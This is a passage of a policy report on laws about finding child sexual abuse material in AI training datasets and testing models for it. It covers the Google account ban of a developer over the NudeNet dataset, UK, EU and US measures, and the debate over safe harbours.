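People who handle training data risk losing their online accounts as well as being prosecuted. Mark Russo, an independent app developer, lost access to his Google account after he uploaded the NudeNet dataset to Google Drive, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. NudeNet is a widely used collection of nude images that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection later audited. Russo was building an app that detects explicit pictures on a user's own device, and he wanted to measure how well it worked. He believed NudeNet was a reputable research dataset containing only adults.

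Google's systems detected abuse images among the files, and on 31 July 2025 Russo lost 14 years of email and the services that ran his apps and their advertising. He appealed the same day and explained where the images had come from. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. Russo also contacted NCMEC and the Canadian centre. His tip started the Canadian centre's investigation, which led to the dataset's removal.

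Months later, Russo still had no access to his Google account. Google reinstated it only after a reporter from 404 Media asked about it. A spokesperson said that Google had correctly detected CSAM, but that its review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious". Russo said he had tried to do the right thing and been punished for it.

404 Media knew of no other developer whom Google had banned for using NudeNet, and it reported no criminal charge against Russo. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that a person can report abuse images to the right organisations and still lose their livelihood for months, because those organisations do not control whether a company closes an account. A legal defence for auditors would not have restored Russo's account either, unless it also covered private companies' decisions.

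### What new laws would change

Lawmakers in the UK, the EU, California and the US Congress have proposed or passed measures that concern training data or models that produce abuse imagery. None of these measures expressly requires a developer to search its training data for CSAM.

| Measure | Status | Who may search or test | What it requires | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing defence | Ministers have had the power to create it since June 2026 | People a minister authorises | Testers must follow the conditions of their authorisation | Loss of authorisation, and possibly a fine |
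| UK offence for image generators | Passed, but not in force in August 2026 | Police, intelligence agencies and Ofcom, for their work | Nobody may make, possess or supply a model made for CSAM | Up to 5 years in prison |
| US PROACTIV AI Data Act | In a Senate committee, with no further action by June 2026 | Developers and data collectors, with some protection from lawsuits | Nothing, because the guidance is voluntary | Loss of the protection |
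| EU ban on AI systems that generate CSAM | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Depends on national law | Adequate safeguards, which can include data cleaning | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU child sexual abuse directive | Provisional agreement in June 2026 | Depends on national law | Countries must criminalise AI systems made for CSAM | Criminal penalties under national law |
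| EU training data summary | Applies to new general-purpose models from August 2025 | No new permission | A public summary of training data | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's training data law | Took effect in January 2026 | No new permission | A public description of datasets | The law sets no penalty of its own |

### The UK's defence for authorised testers

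The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a government minister create a defence for people who test technology with official permission. These people could check whether somebody made or adapted a model to create CSAM, or whether an ordinary model can be used to create it. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but nobody can use the defence until a minister makes regulations that set it out and then authorises particular people to use it.

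The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson presented the plan to the House of Lords in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). The government also intends to set up an expert group to prevent illegal images from leaking and to support the researchers who have to see them, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

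An earlier version of the bill would have allowed testing only to investigate image generators made for child sexual abuse. The UK government widened it because developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether their fixes worked. The new version also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*). The final Act includes the offence of possessing written advice on abusing children, so authorised testers could examine chatbots as well as image generators.

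The defence is less useful for people who search datasets. The Act defines the permitted activity as testing technology, and a collection of photographs is not obviously a technology. The defence also covers activities "in connection with" a test, which might allow an authorised tester to inspect the training data of the model they are testing. It probably would not cover a researcher auditing a public dataset before anyone trains a model on it.

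Testing also remains voluntary. Technology companies and child safety charities are the likely testers, but some campaigners said the government needed to go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. One demand was for developers to be required to use the new defence. Without such a requirement, the companies most willing to seek permission may be those that already take the most care.

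### The UK offence for abuse-image generators

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create CSAM. This includes programs, electronic information and services, so the offence could apply to the small add-on models that offenders share as well as to complete image generators. Such models were not illegal before, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The offence had not come into force when the government's legislation website published its August 2026 text of the Act.

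A person accused of possessing or supplying such a model has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Online hosts are not liable for a model a user uploaded if they did not know about it and removed it promptly once they found out. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is guilty too.

This offence is unlikely to cover a developer that carelessly trains a general image model on web data, because the developer made the model to draw all kinds of things, even if some of the training images show abuse. Someone who later fine-tunes that model to create CSAM would commit the offence. The law therefore targets the stage at which abuse images most clearly affect what a model can do, but it gives developers no new reason to search their original datasets.

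The Act also gives ministers power to regulate illegal AI-generated content under the UK's existing online safety law, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. Ministers could use this power to impose broader duties on chatbot companies.

### A US bill about searching datasets

The PROACTIV AI Data Act deals with training data more directly than the UK law does. US Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it on 22 July 2025. Cornyn said that technology companies were often "unwittingly" giving offenders the tools to create abuse material (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2025).

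The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give NIST a year to publish voluntary guidance on detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in training datasets. NIST would work with NCMEC, the Department of Justice and others, and the National Science Foundation would support research into better methods. The guidance would apply only to datasets created with web crawlers or similar tools, so it would not cover a company's training on its own users' photographs.

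The bill would protect developers and data collectors who follow the guidance from lawsuits over detecting, removing and reporting the material, unless they act with intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness or gross negligence. It would not change the existing reporting duty.

The bill's protection may not extend to criminal charges. It blocks any "cause of action", a term that normally refers to civil lawsuits, while section 2258B explicitly covers criminal charges as well. A developer that kept abuse images during a search could therefore still worry about prosecution. The bill also covers only people who make AI systems available or specialise in collecting training data, so independent auditors such as Thiel's team at Stanford, which did neither, might get no protection.

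The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it, and LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) recorded no further action by June 2026. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Congress has made more progress on a bill to protect a smaller group, cloud companies that store CSAM for the police. The Senate passed it in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The companies would need a contract with a law enforcement agency or prosecutor and would have to meet security requirements. Lawmakers may find this bill easier to accept because the police choose who handles the images, whereas the PROACTIV bill would protect any developer or data collector who followed the guidance.

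### The EU's ban and its safeguards

The EU added its ban to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban was not in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council, which represents national governments, introduced it in March 2026, while the Parliament proposed a similar ban on intimate images made without consent (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment entered into force on 27 July (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), and companies had until 2 December to comply (European Parliament's *AI Act*). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the new bans.

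The ban prohibits companies from selling or releasing systems they intend for producing CSAM. It also prohibits them from releasing a general system if CSAM is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have no adequate safeguards against it. The official explanation that accompanies the ban lists examples of safeguards, starting with "data cleaning" and including training a model to refuse requests, filtering its outputs and detecting abusive users.

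A company can therefore choose which safeguards to use, provided they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent CSAM or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. It could argue that strong output filters make up for weak data cleaning. This argument would be harder to make for an open-weight model, because users can remove the filters. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises companies to prioritize filtering their training data (Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*).

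The explanation limits what developers of open-weight models must prevent. They have to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards that do not involve "significant technical modification". This suggests that they may not be responsible if an offender extensively fine-tunes the model. They are also expected to make corrections that are reasonable given how they released the model. Courts and regulators have yet to decide where these limits lie.

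Proving that its safeguards work is a more serious difficulty for a company. The most direct test is to try to make the model produce CSAM, which may be a crime. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the AI Act generally does not apply to testing before release, but requires such testing to follow other EU law. The new ban allows a defence for people who act with legal permission, but each country decides who has that permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company may therefore have to prove that its model is safe in a country that forbids the most direct test.

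### The EU's separate criminal law

The EU's revised directive on child sexual abuse could make national criminal laws more alike. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 22 June 2026 that also gives victims more time to seek prosecution, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Countries would have to criminalise designing, adapting, distributing or supplying AI systems to create CSAM, a requirement the IWF (2026) welcomed as closing gaps offenders had exploited.

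At that point the directive still needed formal approval from both the Parliament and the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*. EU countries also have to write a directive into their own laws before it can take full effect. Like the UK offence, this directive is aimed at people who build systems for abuse, not developers who fail to clean a general dataset.

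A separate EU proposal would require internet companies to detect, report and remove CSAM on their services. The Commission was still asking for faster progress on it in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The proposal concerns material on online services, so if it passes, it might help keep CSAM out of training data mainly by reducing the number of abuse images that crawlers can collect.

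### What developers must disclose

The EU and California both require developers to publish some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must use an official template to publish a summary that names major public datasets and the most heavily crawled websites, and describes in general terms how they removed illegal content. Developers that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

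California's Assembly Bill 2013 covers generative AI systems that people in the state can use. Developers must describe where their datasets came from, roughly how many items the datasets contain and whether they include personal information. Developers must also describe any cleaning of the data and its purpose. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

These rules can help an outsider find out that a company used a dataset with a known problem. If LAION-5B appeared in a developer's summary, a journalist could ask whether the developer used the cleaned version. But neither law requires a child-safety audit, and a company could truthfully write that it removed illegal images with automated tools without stating how many it found or how many the tools were likely to miss.

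A stronger disclosure law could require every developer to publish the kind of scan results that Amazon gave Senator Grassley, along with the number of items scanned. These figures would not identify victims and would reveal little about a company's trade secrets.

### Would a safe harbour excuse careless collection?

Supporters of a safe harbour want more people to look for abuse images and report what they find. At present, a company that knows it has such images must report them and may be criminally liable, which gives it a reason not to look. A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of looking and reporting. It could also let researchers test a detector on real abuse images, which is the only direct way to measure how many it misses.

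Critics fear that offenders could pose as researchers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting legal protection to people whom a company employs or contracts to test its models. This would keep out most impostors, but it would also exclude the independent auditors who found CSAM in LAION-5B and NudeNet after the datasets' makers had missed it. The UK's system of authorising individual testers seems better suited to independent work, if ministers will authorise people with no connection to the companies they examine.

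Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some US politicians would rather punish large technology companies than help them. Others doubt that every company would use the protection. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but is not convinced that xAI, the maker of Grok, is much interested in a safer model. A safe harbour removes one reason not to test, but a company that doesn't want to test will still need a legal duty or some other pressure to do so.

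The strongest objection to a safe harbour is that it could reward developers who scan their data only after training on it. Suppose a company downloads 5 billion pictures, trains a model on them and scans them a year later. It finds 3,000 abuse images, deletes them and reports them to NCMEC. If a safe harbour protected the company from all claims about those images, the survivors pictured in them would lose any chance of compensation for the use of those images in training.

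The PROACTIV bill would not go that far, because it protects only detection, removal and reporting. Survivors could still try to sue over the training itself, but the company might argue that it took reasonable care by following official guidance. Whether that defense succeeded would depend partly on what the guidance said. If NIST told developers to scan before training, a company that scanned a year after training could not claim to have followed it.

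Fear of prosecution is also a poor excuse for not searching for known images. Thiel's audit and several companies' scans of their own training data were possible under current law. CHILD USA, a child protection think tank, examines whether existing US and Canadian laws hold developers and dataset holders accountable, as well as the people who use their models to make CSAM. A broad safe harbour could weaken that accountability without making it much easier to search for known images.

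The case for legal protection is much stronger where the law blocks the work, as it does when people test whether a model can produce CSAM or outside auditors need to verify suspected images. Lawmakers could limit protection to those activities and require anyone who uses it to work under supervision, report confirmed CSAM promptly and publish the number of images found. A developer would be protected for a proper search but still responsible for collecting the images and training a model on them.
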